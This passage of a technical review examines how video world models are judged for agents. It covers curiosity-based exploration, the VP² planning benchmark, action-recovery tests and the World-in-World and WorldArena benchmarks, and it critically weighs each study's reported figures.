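Accuracy over several steps mattered here, so the maze is a harder test of a model than one-step exploration. But Chiappa and colleagues compared their agent only with a random one. Without a run that used the real maze as the predictor, we can't tell how much of the possible gain their model achieved.

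### Rewarding an agent for prediction errors

The two methods above rely on correct predictions. *Curiosity*, in the technical sense, relies on wrong ones. The agent receives a reward whenever its model fails to predict what happens next:

$$r_t = \left\| f(x_t, a_t) - \phi(x_{t+1}) \right\|^2$$

Here φ turns a frame into a list of features, and *f* is the model's prediction of those features. As the model learns, familiar places stop giving a reward and the agent moves on.

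Burda, Edwards and colleagues (2018), in *Large-Scale Study of Curiosity-Driven Learning*, trained agents with prediction error as their only reward in 54 environments, 48 of them Atari games. With features learned by guessing which action the agent had taken, the agents earned more game reward than random play in 75% of the Atari games. In Breakout, for instance, hitting more bricks creates new patterns that are hard to predict, while running out of lives brings back the familiar starting wall. Predicting raw pixels worked badly in every environment. The researchers suggest that a pixel model is hard to learn and that small irrelevant details may dominate its errors.

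A curious agent's score doesn't measure its model's accuracy, because the agent is rewarded for the model's prediction errors. In a game without randomness, a perfect model would make no errors, so the agent would get no reward for exploring.

#### The noisy television

Randomness causes the opposite problem. For a random pixel *y* and a prediction *f*, the expected squared error is

$$\mathbb{E}\left[(f-y)^2\right] = \left(f-\mathbb{E}[y]\right)^2 + \mathrm{Var}(y)$$

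Learning can remove the first term but not the second. If a television in the maze shows black or white at random, each of its pixels gives an average reward of at least 0.25 for as long as the agent watches.

*How to Stay Curious while Avoiding Noisy TVs using Aleatoric Uncertainty Estimation* (2021) traces this problem back to work by Jürgen Schmidhuber in 1991. An early remedy was to reward the agent for the fall in prediction error over time instead of the error itself. Another was to use only features that the agent can affect, but this fails if the agent has a remote control for the television. Burda and colleagues gave an agent control of a television in a 3D maze and found that it could use the television to earn reward without making real progress.

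Informed exploration is less prone to this. A television that the agent can't control looks the same in the predicted frames for every action, so it doesn't affect which action the agent chooses.

### Seeking disagreement between models

Sekar, Rybkin and colleagues (2020), in *Planning to Explore via Self-Supervised World Models*, replaced prediction error with disagreement. Their agent, Plan2Explore, trains five small networks to predict the features of the next frame. Its reward is the variance of their predictions $\mu_1, \dots, \mu_K$ around the mean $\bar\mu$:

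$$D(s_t,a_t) = \frac{1}{K-1}\sum_{k=1}^{K}\left(\mu_k - \bar\mu\right)^2$$

The networks disagree in a new place. In front of the random television, networks trained on squared error all come to predict mid-grey, so their disagreement fades as they see more pictures. Averaging helps here, although it makes a predicted Pong ball too blurred for a controller to use. If each network has seen *n* independent pictures, the expected disagreement is roughly 0.25/*n* per pixel, or 0.025 after ten pictures and 0.00025 after a thousand.

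Plan2Explore also trains its exploration policy on futures imagined by its world model, so it can head for places where it expects disagreement. An ordinary curious agent learns that a place was novel only after visiting it, when it is already less novel. A version of Plan2Explore that planned only one step beyond its recorded experience did worse. The imagined futures consist of compressed states, so this kind of exploration doesn't need predicted frames.

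Sekar and colleagues then tested the resulting model by using it for control. After the agent had explored without any reward, they supplied a reward function, trained a policy entirely inside the model, and ran it in the actual environment. On 20 simulated control tasks with image input, this approach generally performed better than earlier exploration methods. It came close to Dreamer, an agent that also trains inside its own world model but had received the task's reward throughout training.

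In one comparison, Dreamer was trained to make a simulated cheetah run forward, and its model was then used for running backward and flipping in either direction. Dreamer did about as well on the three new tasks as random exploration, while Plan2Explore did well on all four. Both agents used the same kind of model, so the difference must come largely from the data they had collected. This is good evidence about a model's usefulness because the policy had practised only inside the model, although each result rests on only three random seeds.

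### Exploration with recent video models

In current video world models, exploration mostly serves to collect training data. Hansen and Wang used it as one source of data for adapting their model to the ten new tasks mentioned earlier. To measure novelty without a second network, they decode a predicted code into a frame, encode that frame again, and compute how far the result is from the original code. They divide this distance by the amount of motion, because fast scenes raise it even when the model is reliable. The agent simulates candidate action sequences 32 steps ahead, follows the one with the highest novelty for 16 steps, and then plans again.

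One study collected 50 episodes per task in several ways and adapted a copy of the model to each set. The copy adapted to episodes of random play scored 0.118 on the study's planning scale.

| Source of new data | PSNR gain over repeating the last frame | Planning score |
|---|---|---|
| None | −12.5 dB | 0.276 |
| Doing nothing | +0.7 dB | 0.163 |
| Random actions | +2.7 dB | 0.228 |
| Curiosity | +3.0 dB | 0.325 |
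| Expert policies | +2.8 dB | 0.362 |
| Human play | +3.9 dB | 0.362 |

The model adapted on curiosity data reached 90% of the score obtained with expert or human data. It scored 0.097 higher than the model adapted on random actions, although their PSNR gains differed by only 0.3 decibels and both models responded equally strongly to swapped actions. Small gaps between these scores may again be noise.

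An agent that seeks out a video model's errors can end up favoring fast motion. *PROWL* (Güzel, Seidenschwarz and colleagues, 2026) trained a policy to find situations in Minecraft where a video model makes large errors, then trained the model on them. A penalty kept the policy close to another policy pretrained on human play. When the penalty was too weak, the policy swung the camera around about twice as fast as the better-behaved versions did. Fast camera motion, unlike television noise, is predictable in principle, but learning to predict it uses capacity that the model needs for other things.

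With a stronger penalty, the model improved more than with the same amount of extra training on data from the unmodified policy. But the researchers measured this improvement by prediction error, so it is unclear whether the model also became more useful for control.

Curiosity can even make a model respond less accurately to actions. In *Training Controllable World Models via Action Influence Maximization*, Bateman, Yin and colleagues (2026) added 500 episodes of other data to about 3,000 expert demonstrations of the block-pushing task PushT. They gave each model actions from a weak policy and measured its recall separately for the pixels showing the robot's tip and those showing the block.

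| Training data | Tip | Block |
|---|---|---|
| 3,000 expert episodes | 0.267 | 0.322 |
| 300,000 expert episodes | 0.275 | 0.400 |
| 3,000 plus 500 from curiosity | 0.222 | 0.393 |
| 3,000 plus 500 from their method | 0.485 | 0.403 |

Curiosity data helped the model predict the block but made it worse at predicting the tip, which the actions control directly. The proposed method rewards an agent for transitions that reveal which action caused them and for reaching states that the data lacks. It nearly doubled the tip score. The reason is less clear, because removing either part of the reward barely changed the combined score for tip and block (0.344 with both parts, 0.344 and 0.340 with one). The benefit may come from something all the versions share, such as exploring close to the expert demonstrations.

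### When is an exploration gain evidence about the model?

An exploration score depends on the model, the novelty measure and the algorithm that learns from the data. To isolate the model's effect, a tester has to change only the model, as Oh and colleagues did when they replaced their network with the emulator. Few later studies make this comparison. Most keep the model's design fixed and change how the agent collects data, so they mainly compare novelty measures.

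*Building World Models from Intrinsic Motivation* (Keller, Kutscher and colleagues, 2026) is the largest comparison of this kind, testing 24 exploration rewards in one Dreamer-style agent. On 25 simulated control tasks with joint readings as input, many of the rewards led to policies as good as those of an agent trained on the task itself. In Craftax, a game of gathering and crafting with image input, the best reward reached only 51% of the task-trained agent's performance. Several rewards that had beaten random exploration on the control tasks gave no benefit in Craftax. Simple prediction error, the kind of reward most exposed to the television problem, did very well there.

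Of the three kinds of world model tried with these rewards, the kind that reconstructs frames generally did best. But with rewards for learning distinguishable skills, the other two kinds did better in Craftax. Which model wins a comparison may therefore depend on the novelty measure the tester uses.

Like pixel error, a novelty measure can miss what matters in a frame. *GameBoyWorlds* (2026), a set of video games for testing agents that improve themselves, rewards agents for reaching unfamiliar frames. A new line of dialogue in a familiar text box fills so little of the screen that the frame counts as a near-duplicate, so the paper adds a separate reward for new text. Similarly, when a two-pixel bullet appears in a new place, only four pixels change, and the kernel of Oh and colleagues still gives a similarity of 0.96. A better model can't correct this, because the agent would overlook the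 bullet even if the emulator supplied the frames.

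## Do image-quality scores pick the best model for a planning robot?

Image-quality scores sometimes pick the best model for a planning robot, but not reliably. *A Control-Centric Benchmark for Video Prediction* (Tian, Finn and Wu, 2023) introduces VP² (Video Prediction for Visual Planning), a benchmark that scores a video model by how often a robot that plans with it completes its task. In tests of several models with a simulated robot arm, the model with the best Fréchet Video Distance (FVD) succeeded most often on one task, but on another task the model with the best FVD tied for last place.

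### Visual foresight

The robot in VP² plans by *visual foresight*, a form of model-predictive control in which the goal is a picture. Informed exploration chose the action whose predicted frame looked least familiar, while visual foresight looks for actions whose predicted frames resemble the goal image. In VP², one round of planning goes like this:

1. The planner receives the last two camera frames and a goal image, such as a desk with its slide open.
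2. It samples 200 random sequences of arm movements, or 800 for the drawer and the slide.
3. The video model predicts ten frames for each sequence.
4. A cost function compares those frames with the goal image and adds up the results.
5. The planner shifts its sampling distribution towards the sequences with low cost.
6. The robot carries out only the first action of the plan, and planning starts again from the new camera frame.

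Step 5 uses a method called *model-predictive path integral control* (MPPI). It doesn't simply keep the best sequence, but averages all of them, with more weight on the cheaper ones. If sequence *k* has cost $C_k$ and its action at step *t* is $a_t^{(k)}$, the new average is

$$\bar{a}_t = \sum_k w_k\, a_t^{(k)}, \qquad w_k = \frac{e^{-\gamma C_k}}{\sum_j e^{-\gamma C_j}}$$

Here γ is a scaling factor, not a discount, and VP² sets it to 0.05. Three sequences with costs of 100, 120 and 140 would then get weights of 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09. If their first actions move the gripper 0.4 to the right, 0.1 to the right and 0.6 to the left, the weighted average is a move of about 0.24 to the right.

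A badly drawn wall behind the desk does no harm if it looks the same for every sequence, because adding the same amount to every cost leaves the weights unchanged. An error about whether the gripper touches a handle changes some costs and not others, so it does change the weights.

### What VP² holds fixed

VP² supplies everything except the video model. It has two simulated settings. In the first, built with the robosuite simulator, a robot arm must push one of four objects across a table, with 25 start-and-goal pairs for each object. In the second, RoboDesk, the arm must press a red, green or blue button, open a drawer or a slide, or push an upright or flat block off the desk, with 30 pairs for each task. Together, the settings have 11 task categories and 310 task instances.

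The goal images come from runs in the simulator, so the robot can always reach them. VP² uses the simulator's internal state to check whether the robot has succeeded. For training, it provides 50,000 recordings of scripted pushes and 35,000 of scripted desk tasks, with random noise added to the actions.

For pushing, the planner minimizes the squared pixel difference between the predicted frames and the goal image. For the desk tasks, Tian and colleagues got better results by adding a classifier for each task, a small network trained to predict from one frame whether the task is done.

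Running the planner with the simulator itself in place of the video model gives a rough upper limit on the learned models' success rate, because any failures that remain must come from the planner or the cost function. On the flat block this limit was only 13%, which makes that task nearly useless for comparing models.

### Two tasks, opposite answers

Tian and colleagues first compared two recurrent networks, FitVid and SVG′. They trained one version of each on squared pixel error alone and two with an added LPIPS loss, weighted at 1 or 10. The versions of each network therefore had the same design but different image scores. The results for two of the desk tasks follow.

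| Model | LPIPS weight | Slide: FVD | Slide: SSIM | Slide: success | Upright block: FVD | Upright block: SSIM | Upright block: success |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FitVid | 0 | 15.1 | 0.958 | 38% | 20.5 | 0.944 | 50% |
| FitVid | 1 | 10.2 | 0.949 | 36% | 9.8 | 0.933 | 75% |
| FitVid | 10 | 9.8 | 0.936 | 13% | 7.3 | 0.928 | 83% |
| SVG′ | 0 | 22.5 | 0.906 | 58% | 18.3 | 0.913 | 47% |
| SVG′ | 1 | 4.9 | 0.897 | 10% | 11.0 | 0.909 | 68% |
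| SVG′ | 10 | 22.6 | 0.882 | 10% | 18.9 | 0.904 | 20% |

On the upright block, FVD was a good guide. The three models with the best FVD were also the three most successful, in the same order. FitVid's FVD fell from 20.5 to 7.3 as its success rose from 50% to 83%.

On the slide task, models with better FVD mostly had lower success rates. Ordered from best FVD to worst, the six models succeeded 10%, 13%, 36%, 38%, 58% and 10% of the time, so success rose as FVD worsened for all but the last model. Adding a small perceptual loss to SVG′ improved its FVD from 22.5 to 4.9 but cut its success rate from 58% to 10%.

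Within each network, SSIM did better on the slide, where it fell whenever success fell. But on the upright block, it fell as FitVid's success rose. SSIM would also have been misleading for comparing the two networks on the slide, where the most successful model had only the fourth-highest SSIM. A developer with all these scores would have seen that they conflicted but not known which to trust for a new task.

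With 30 start-and-goal pairs, each success rate near 50% has a standard error of about 9 points, so the gap between 38% and 36% could easily be chance. The drop from 58% to 10% is too large to be explained by chance in the trials, but random variation in training might explain part of it, because the researchers appear to have trained each version only once.

In FVD's defence, every FVD difference in the table is smaller than the 50 points or so that mattered to Unterthiner and colleagues' human raters. FVD scores aren't strictly comparable between datasets, but perhaps nobody should have expected such small gaps to predict anything, even though papers do rank models by gaps of this size.

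#### The other tasks

The results elsewhere were mixed. On the red button task, FitVid had almost the same SSIM with an LPIPS weight of 1 as with a weight of 10 (0.975 and 0.973) and similar FVD (5.9 and 6.8), but it succeeded 82% of the time with the weight of 1 and 32% with the weight of 10. In the pushing tasks, SVG′ trained on squared error alone had the worst LPIPS of all six models and a lower SSIM than any version of FitVid, yet it succeeded 80% of the time, compared with 67% for the FitVid version with the best LPIPS and SSIM.

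The scores were more useful for spotting a broken model. On the blue button task, one version of SVG′ had an FVD of 41.8 and succeeded 25% of the time. The other five models had FVDs between 6.3 and 16.7 and succeeded at least 88% of the time. Tian and colleagues also found that image scores agreed somewhat better with success on the green button and drawer tasks.

The effect of a perceptual loss on control depends on its weight. There are 12 combinations of network and task if we leave out the flat block and count pushing as one task. With a weight of 1, success rose or stayed within two points in all of them except SVG′ on the slide. With a weight of 10, success fell in all of them except FitVid on the upright block.

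### The slide that opened by itself

Tian and colleagues show one way a realistic-looking prediction can ruin a plan. A model with good perceptual scores produced crisp frames in which the slide moved on its own. If the model predicts that the slide will open whatever the robot does, the planner will rate a sequence of actions that never touches the slide as highly as one that pulls it open.

FVD may barely register this fault, because it compares videos only as a group and the scripted recordings often show a slide opening.

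*iVideoGPT* (Wu, Yin and colleagues, 2024) reports a related fault in its own model, which predicts compressed codes instead of pixels. The model's prediction errors on held-out recordings of the slide task were very low overall, but the robot opened the slide only 16% of the time. In some recordings the gripper narrowly missed the handle, but the model predicted that the slide would open. At 64 by 64 pixels, even people have trouble seeing whether the gripper is touching the handle.

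Planning makes even rare mistakes of this kind harmful. If the model wrongly predicts success for 1% of the sequences that fail, 800 sampled sequences will include about eight false successes, which may easily outnumber the true ones.

Wu and colleagues suspect that compressing frames into codes made results worse by losing detail. They point out that FitVid and SVG′, which they call end-to-end models, did much better on the slide than models with a separate compression stage. But MCVD, a diffusion model that works directly on the images, opened the slide only 18% of the time, which weakens this evidence.

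### Size, data and disagreement

Tian and colleagues found no strong trend toward better performance with larger models on the pushing tasks. They tested versions of FitVid with 2.3, 6.5 and 302 million parameters and versions of SVG′ with between 21.5 and 325 million. Some of the larger SVG′ models did slightly better. The researchers suspect that the full FitVid had overfitted to the action sequences in the recordings.

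With training sets of 1,000, 5,000, 15,000, 30,000 and 50,000 recorded pushes, the gains from more data soon levelled off. The paper explains that a script produced all the recordings, so additional ones contain much the same actions. A planner samples actions at random, so it needs a model that can also predict the results of actions the script never tried.

They therefore tested whether a planner could avoid sequences that the model doesn't understand. They trained four copies of a model and had all of them predict every sequence. If $I^{(i)}$ is the video from copy *i* and $\bar{I}$ is the average of the four, the disagreement is

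$$\delta = \max_i \left\| I^{(i)} - \bar{I} \right\|_1$$

The planner subtracted 0.01δ from the sequence's score. This penalizes disagreement between the networks, whereas Plan2Explore rewards an agent for seeking it out. The penalty slightly improved success on the upright block, made little difference on the green button and slightly reduced success on the slide. The case for the method is weak, because each task had only two runs and the method takes four times as much computation. It also wouldn't help if all four copies had learned that slides open by themselves.

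Tian and colleagues acknowledge that VP²'s tasks are short and simulated, and that results on robot manipulation may not carry over to other uses of video models. They recommend using it alongside other scores. VP² is also slow, because the planner has to predict ten frames for 200 sequences before every action. On one graphics card, this took 1.2 seconds with the standard SVG′, 5.6 with the full FitVid and 220 with MCVD.

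### Can a network recover the action from the predicted frames?

In *Action-conditioned Benchmarking of Robotic Video Prediction Models* (2019), Serra Nunes, Dehban and colleagues proposed an earlier test that needs no planner or robot. They reasoned that if a prediction reflects the robot's action, the action should be recoverable from the predicted frames.

They used the BAIR dataset, which contains about 43,500 recordings of a robot arm moving at random among objects. Five video models each received two frames and predicted the next 28. For each model, the researchers then trained a small network to look at two consecutive predicted frames and estimate how far the gripper had moved in each direction. They scored the estimates by

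$$R^2 = 1 - \frac{\sum_i (a_i - \hat{a}_i)^2}{\sum_i (a_i - \bar{a})^2}$$

where $a_i$ is a true movement, $\hat{a}_i$ the estimate and $\bar{a}$ the average movement. Perfect estimates give 1, and always guessing the average gives 0.

| Video model | FVD | R² |
|---|---|---|
| SAVP-VAE | 409.8 | 0.84 |
| SV2P | 691.1 | 0.87 |
| SVG-LP (receives no actions) | 728.2 | −0.06 |
| SAVP | 738.3 | 0.60 |
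| CDNA | 943.5 | 0.43 |
| Real frames | 0 | 0.82 |

SVG-LP can't be used for planning because it doesn't receive the action, yet it had a better FVD than two of the models that do. FVD and R² ranked the other four models in the same order, except that the top two were swapped. PSNR and SSIM ranked CDNA above SAVP, even though actions were easier to recover from SAVP's predictions. SAVP's adversarial training makes its predictions sharper but lowers its PSNR and SSIM.

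Serra Nunes and colleagues also calculated the ordinary scores, PSNR and SSIM, from a single prediction, because a robot can't know in advance which of a model's predictions will come true. Researchers often let a model that can generate several futures make 100 predictions per recording and count only the closest, as Wu and colleagues still did in 2024. A model can score well this way by guessing, since one guess in 100 is likely to be close.

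The action-recovery test also has a weakness. A separate network is trained on each model's videos, so the test measures whether the action can be recovered from them, not whether the prediction is right. The last row of the table hints at this, since the networks recovered actions better from two models' predictions than from real frames. Serra Nunes and colleagues suggest that a slightly blurred background made the arm easier to pick out, and that the models' random variables may account for things the camera can't see. But a model that painted the action as a coloured patch in the corner of each frame could also score close to 1. So could a model that showed the gripper passing straight through every object, because the test covers only the gripper's movement. The researchers planned to add object positions later.

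The test is therefore best at ruling models out. A low R² means the predictions don't show what the robot did, but predictions with a high R² may still not show what happened to the slide.

### Results on VP² since 2023

The best recent results on VP² are barely better than the original ones. The table gives average success rates in per cent for four of the five models that Tian and colleagues tested, for iVideoGPT, and for ORV. Yang, Li and colleagues (2025) built ORV on a pretrained video generator with two billion parameters. The averages leave out the flat-block task and count pushing as one task.

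| Task | SVG′ | FitVid | MCVD | MaskViT | iVideoGPT | ORV | Simulator |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pushing | 80 | 68 | 77 | 83 | 78 | 81 | 94 |
| Blue button | 97 | 94 | 95 | 95 | 96 | 97 | 100 |
| Green button | 81 | 84 | 83 | 64 | 83 | 86 | 97 |
| Red button | 76 | 59 | 73 | 24 | 92 | 93 | 90 |
| Upright block | 49 | 51 | 57 | 62 | 45 | 45 | 90 |
| Drawer | 17 | 25 | 12 | 4 | 38 | 41 | 77 |
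| Slide | 57 | 35 | 18 | 9 | 16 | 20 | 72 |
| Average | 65.3 | 59.5 | 59.4 | 48.6 | 63.9 | 66.0 | 88.4 |

Yang and colleagues' table doesn't include SVG′, so ORV appears to lead by two points. Its lead over SVG′, a 2019 design, is 0.7 points, which is too small to mean much. No model is best at every task. ORV is far ahead of SVG′ on the drawer and the red button, but far behind it on the slide.

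iVideoGPT and ORV both did better on the red button than the simulator, which should have been the upper limit. The margin is less than one of the 30 start-and-goal pairs, so it may be chance. Wu and colleagues offer another explanation, which is that the classifiers in the cost function are flawed. They found that a classifier could give high marks to predicted videos that were poor or unlikely to end in success. With a faulty cost function, perfect predictions don't guarantee the best plans. The fault probably hurts learned models more than the simulator, because their frames look less like the ones on which the classifiers were trained. Part of the 22-point gap between ORV and the simulator may therefore come from the classifiers and not from ORV's grasp of how objects move.

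The choice of planner matters at least as much as the choice of video model. In early trials of the pushing tasks with SVG′, Tian and colleagues got 87% success with one alternative planner and 48% with another, a wider gap than the one between the best and worst video models in the table. Two later papers change the planning setup, so their results should not be ranked with those in the table. *Co-Evolving Latent Action World Models* (2025) samples 50 sequences per step, where the standard planner uses at least 200, and reports that sampling more raises success. *Vision-Language Model Predictive Control for Manipulation Planning and Trajectory Generation* (2025) replaces both the planner and the cost function and clearly beats the VP² baseline.

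#### Does better use of actions help?

Two of the newer studies suggest that image-quality scores do pick the best model for planning. Yang and colleagues compared three ways of feeding the robot's actions into ORV. The three versions reached 52.9%, 70.6% and 74.7% of the simulator's success rate. Their FVD on recordings of real robots improved in the same order, from 23.6 to 19.9 to 17.7, and so did their PSNR, so either score would have picked the right version. Three versions are thin evidence, but image scores plausibly work better when the models differ mainly in how well they follow actions, since a model that moves the arm correctly produces better frames and also leads to better plans.

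In *CLAW*, Ayalew, Wheeler and colleagues (2026) trained a model on videos without any record of the robot's actions. The model has to infer a code for the action between two frames, but it can easily bypass this by storing the next frame in the code. An extra loss discourages this shortcut. On the pushing tasks, success was 64% with the extra loss and 17% without it. In four video games, the predictions also responded less to changes in the code without the loss. The 64% is about level with the 65% they quote from *AdaWorld* (Gao, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) for an earlier model that also learned action codes from video.

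CLAW succeeded 12% of the time on the blue button, compared with 10% for random actions and about 95% for models trained with recorded actions. Ayalew and colleagues think the fixed camera makes it hard to infer how far the gripper has moved up or down.

Guo, Ma and colleagues (*FlowDreamer*, 2025) suspect that a loss on frames alone makes a model favour appearance over movement. Their model first predicts how far each visible point will move in three dimensions, with a separate loss for that prediction, and then uses a diffusion model to draw the frame. They report a 6% gain in success on VP² over other models that use depth images. This fits their suspicion but doesn't prove it, because the extra loss also gives the model more information to learn from.

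#### Newer planning tasks

Much recent work on planning from images uses four other tasks: PushT, TwoRoom, moving a cube, and Reacher, in which a two-jointed arm has to reach a target. *PACE-WM* (2026) reports an average success rate of 98% on them, so they leave little room to tell good models apart. Longer tasks leave more room. *VIScore* (2026) lists results for LeWM, a model that succeeds 96% of the time on PushT when the goal is close, but only 57% and then 19% of the time on longer versions. But LeWM predicts compressed internal states rather than frames, so its results can't show whether FVD or SSIM would have picked the right model.

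## Do large video generators help agents choose better actions?

Large video generators can help agents find and recognise things in unfamiliar buildings, but so far they have helped much less with handling objects. The main evidence comes from *World-in-World*, a benchmark in which an agent simulates its options in a video generator before it moves.

Generators such as Alibaba's Wan, Google's Veo and Runway's Gen4 were trained on large collections of general video, and people mostly use them to make clips from a text prompt or a picture. This video covers far more of the world than recordings of one robot arm, but it rarely includes the commands that caused what it shows.

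Few benchmarks test whether a world model's predictions lead to better actions. Jena, Wanaskar and colleagues (2026), in *Do World Models Make Better Robots?*, catalogued 160 benchmarks and found only four that turn predictions into executed actions and score the outcome. VP² also seems to fit their definition, so the true number is probably a little higher.

### Simulating before moving

At each decision in World-in-World, the agent goes through the same loop:

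1. A policy proposes a few plans, each a short sequence of actions.
2. The benchmark's software translates each plan into a form the generator accepts.
3. The generator produces a video of what the agent would see if it followed the plan.
4. A vision-language model, which reads images and text and answers in text, compares the videos and picks a plan.
5. The agent carries out all or part of that plan, then starts again from what it now sees.

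The translation step makes the same test usable for very different generators. For generators that accept text, a template turns each action into a phrase and joins the phrases into a prompt. For those that accept a camera path, each step forward moves the camera 0.2 metres and each turn rotates it 22.5 degrees. Other generators accept the action commands directly.

| Task | Goal | Test set | Plans compared |
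|---|---|---|---|
| Active recognition | Name an object that is partly hidden or seen from an extreme angle | 551 episodes in 29 scenes | 2 |
| Image-goal navigation | Reach the spot shown in a given picture | 144 episodes in 87 scenes | 3 |
| Question answering | Explore a building and answer a question about it | 184 questions in 54 scenes | 3 |
| Manipulation | Push buttons, slide a block, insert a peg or stack cups | 200 episodes | 5 |

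Visual foresight samples hundreds of random action sequences, whereas World-in-World uses the vision-language model to compare a few plans that are already plausible. In active recognition and question answering, the agent also uses the generated views as extra evidence about the scene.

The researchers tested some generators as released and adapted others by *post-training* (here, a short round of further training on about 40,000 clips paired with actions). The navigation clips came from the same simulator as the tests but from different buildings. The table below gives success rates in per cent, except for question answering, which is scored out of 100.

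| Task | Proposing policy | No generator | Best unadapted | Best adapted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recognition | Vision-language model | 50.3 | 64.8 (Runway Gen4) | 62.6 (Wan2.1) |
| Recognition | Simple rules | 39.0 | – | 63.0 (Wan2.1) |
| Navigation | Vision-language model | 35.4 | 43.1 (Wan2.2) | 46.5 (Wan2.2) |
| Navigation | Simple rules | 2.1 | – | 22.9 (Wan2.1) |
| Question answering | Vision-language model | 45.7 | 47.2 (Wan2.2) | 48.6 (LTX-Video) |
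| Manipulation | Vision-language model | 44.5 | 44.5 (LTX-Video, Hunyuan) | 46.5 (SVD) |
| Manipulation | Diffusion policy | 24.0 | – | 44.7 (SVD) |

Runway Gen4 improved recognition substantially. The agent named about 80 more objects correctly out of 551, and took 4.1 steps per episode instead of 6.2. In navigation, the adapted Wan2.2 raised successes from 51 to 67 out of 144. A version of Wan2.1 adapted to a narrower camera view did slightly better, with 70.

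The 2.9-point gain in question answering corresponds to about a tenth of a point on the automatic grader's five-point scale. In manipulation with the vision-language model, the best generator added four successes in 200 episodes, which could easily be chance. The researchers suggest that contact between a gripper and an object is much harder to predict than a change of viewpoint.

### Where do the gains come from?

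The diffusion policy's jump from 24.0% to 44.7% seems to contradict that explanation, but much of the gain may come from the task instruction, which the policy itself did not receive. This policy generates arm movements the way a diffusion model generates images. The researchers removed its text input to make its proposals more varied, so on its own it might push the wrong button or slide the block to the wrong colour. The vision-language model did receive the instruction and could choose the plan whose video showed the arm going to the right place. For that choice, the generator has to show roughly where the arm will go, but not exactly how the objects will respond.

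The simple rules, which pick actions at random with a few restrictions such as never undoing the last turn, raise a similar problem. They reached the goal in 3 of 144 episodes on their own and in 33 with Wan2.1. But the rules can't judge videos, so presumably the vision-language model chose between the plans. The gain would then reflect that model's judgement as well as Wan2.1's predictions.

Stable Video Diffusion (SVD) as released takes only an image as input, so it can't simulate a chosen plan. Yet it raised recognition from 50.3% to 57.7% and navigation from 35.4% to 40.3%. Those gains can't come from predicting the results of particular actions. The extra views may have helped the vision-language model recognise objects, or that model may have chosen better simply because it had to compare several plans.

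The next table separates the effect of adaptation from the effect of a wider view. The unadapted generators received only the view in front of the agent. The researchers made two adapted versions of each model, one with that front view and one with a full panorama.

| Generator | Recognition: unadapted | Adapted, front | Adapted, panorama | Navigation: unadapted | Adapted, front | Adapted, panorama |
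|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SVD | 57.7 | 57.9 | 61.0 | 40.3 | 38.2 | 43.1 |
| Wan2.1 | 58.3 | 62.3 | 62.6 | 38.2 | 48.6 | 45.1 |
| Wan2.2 (5B) | 55.4 | 57.2 | 56.3 | 38.9 | 41.0 | 38.9 |
| Cosmos-Predict2 | 55.4 | 59.0 | 60.3 | 36.8 | 41.0 | 41.7 |

With the front view, three of the four generators did better on both tasks after adaptation, and Wan2.1 improved by ten points in navigation. SVD did not improve, so learning to follow actions does not seem to have helped it. The navigation figures have standard errors of about four points, so only Wan2.1's improvement stands out.

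The gain also depends on the agent. When the researchers replaced their vision-language model (Qwen2.5-VL) with another (InternVL3), navigation without a generator succeeded 13.2% of the time. The adapted SVD raised this to 41.0%, close to the 43.1% that the stronger Qwen2.5-VL agent reached with the same generator. In question answering, InternVL3's score didn't improve, though the agent travelled about a fifth less distance.

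More simulation also helped the agent using the adapted SVD, which recognised 53.4% of objects with an average of three simulations per episode and 61.0% with eleven.

### Attractive video and accurate video

World-in-World is best known for finding that visual quality doesn't guarantee success and that *controllability* matters more. This finding's meaning depends on how the researchers measured visual quality and controllability.

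Two networks trained to predict human preferences scored visual quality, one for aesthetics and one for technical quality. Neither network compares the video with what really happened, so a sharp, well-lit video of the wrong room can get a high score.

Controllability in general means how faithfully predictions change when the actions change. World-in-World measures it as

$$\text{controllability} = 1 - \text{LPIPS}(\hat{x}, x)$$

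where $\hat{x}$ is the predicted view and $x$ is what the agent really sees after taking the action. This is one of the ordinary frame-comparison scores. Across the generators, it rose with success in active recognition, while visual quality was a poor guide.

The finding is evidence against judging a world model by how attractive its videos are. If anything, it suggests that comparing frames with reality is useful. Chen and colleagues' robot experiments also support this, since PSNR ranked models well when the test included unfamiliar actions. In navigation, nearly the whole picture changes when the agent turns, so a model that turns the wrong way gets a bad score, but a gripper that misses a handle by a centimetre changes far fewer pixels.

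The measure also doesn't separate control from appearance. Adapting a generator to the simulator's images teaches it their colours and textures as well as the effects of actions, and learning either lowers LPIPS. To separate the two, a tester could keep the model fixed and swap the actions, as in the PSNR experiments described earlier.

#### More data or a better generator?

The researchers also adapted generators on 400 to 80,000 examples. Recognition rose from 60.3% to 63.3% with Wan2.1 and from 56.8% to 61.0% with SVD. Wan2.2, a newer generator with more pretraining, did about as well as Wan2.1 after both trained on 40,000 examples. The researchers conclude that more data with actions helps more than a better pretrained generator.

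The comparison between the two large Wan models suggests that adapting a generator can help more than switching to a newer one. Before adaptation, the newer model led by 1.3 points in recognition, while adapting the older one raised its score by 4.4 points. Adapting Wan2.1 took only 74 hours on one H100 graphics card. But using 200 times as many examples added only 3 to 4 points, equivalent to about 20 episodes. Runway Gen4 had the highest recognition score without any adaptation, so a better generator can evidently help as well.

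### One generator, three jobs

World-in-World uses a generator to compare plans. *WorldArena* (Shang, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested video models in three other roles, on tasks for a simulated two-armed robot. It scored 14 models on video quality and six of them on two of these roles.

As a *data source*, the model generates videos of a task from a first frame and an instruction. A second network, an *inverse dynamics model*, infers the movements that would produce each video. The researchers then train a policy, π0.5, on 25 generated examples per task and measure how often it succeeds.

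As an *action planner*, the model again starts from a frame and an instruction, but the robot carries out the recovered movements directly. The table gives success rates in per cent.

| Model | Data source: adjust bottle | Data source: click bell | Planner: adjust bottle | Planner: click bell |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Genie Envisioner | 7 | 21 | 10 | 20 |
| TesserAct | 1 | 35 | 1 | 35 |
| RoboMaster | 7 | 68 | 8 | 20 |
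| Vidar | 13 | 53 | 2 | 19 |
| WoW | 45 | 71 | 20 | 21 |
| Wan2.2 | 15 | 41 | 12 | 20 |
| π0.5 trained on real data | 77 | 66 | 77 | 66 |

Examples generated by WoW or RoboMaster were about as good as real data (recordings from the simulator) for teaching π0.5 to click a bell, since differences of two to five points mean little in 100 trials. Without any examples, π0.5 clicked the bell 5% of the time, so examples from every model helped. On the bottle task, even the best generated examples were much worse than real data.

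All six models planned poorly, perhaps partly because of the test. As Shang and colleagues describe it, the model plans a whole sequence from the first frame, so it can't correct mistakes along the way.

A model's success as a data source is a poor predictor of its success as a planner. If we average results across the two tasks, the rank correlation between the roles is only 0.09 for the six models. WoW comes first in both roles, but RoboMaster is second as a data source and fifth as a planner.

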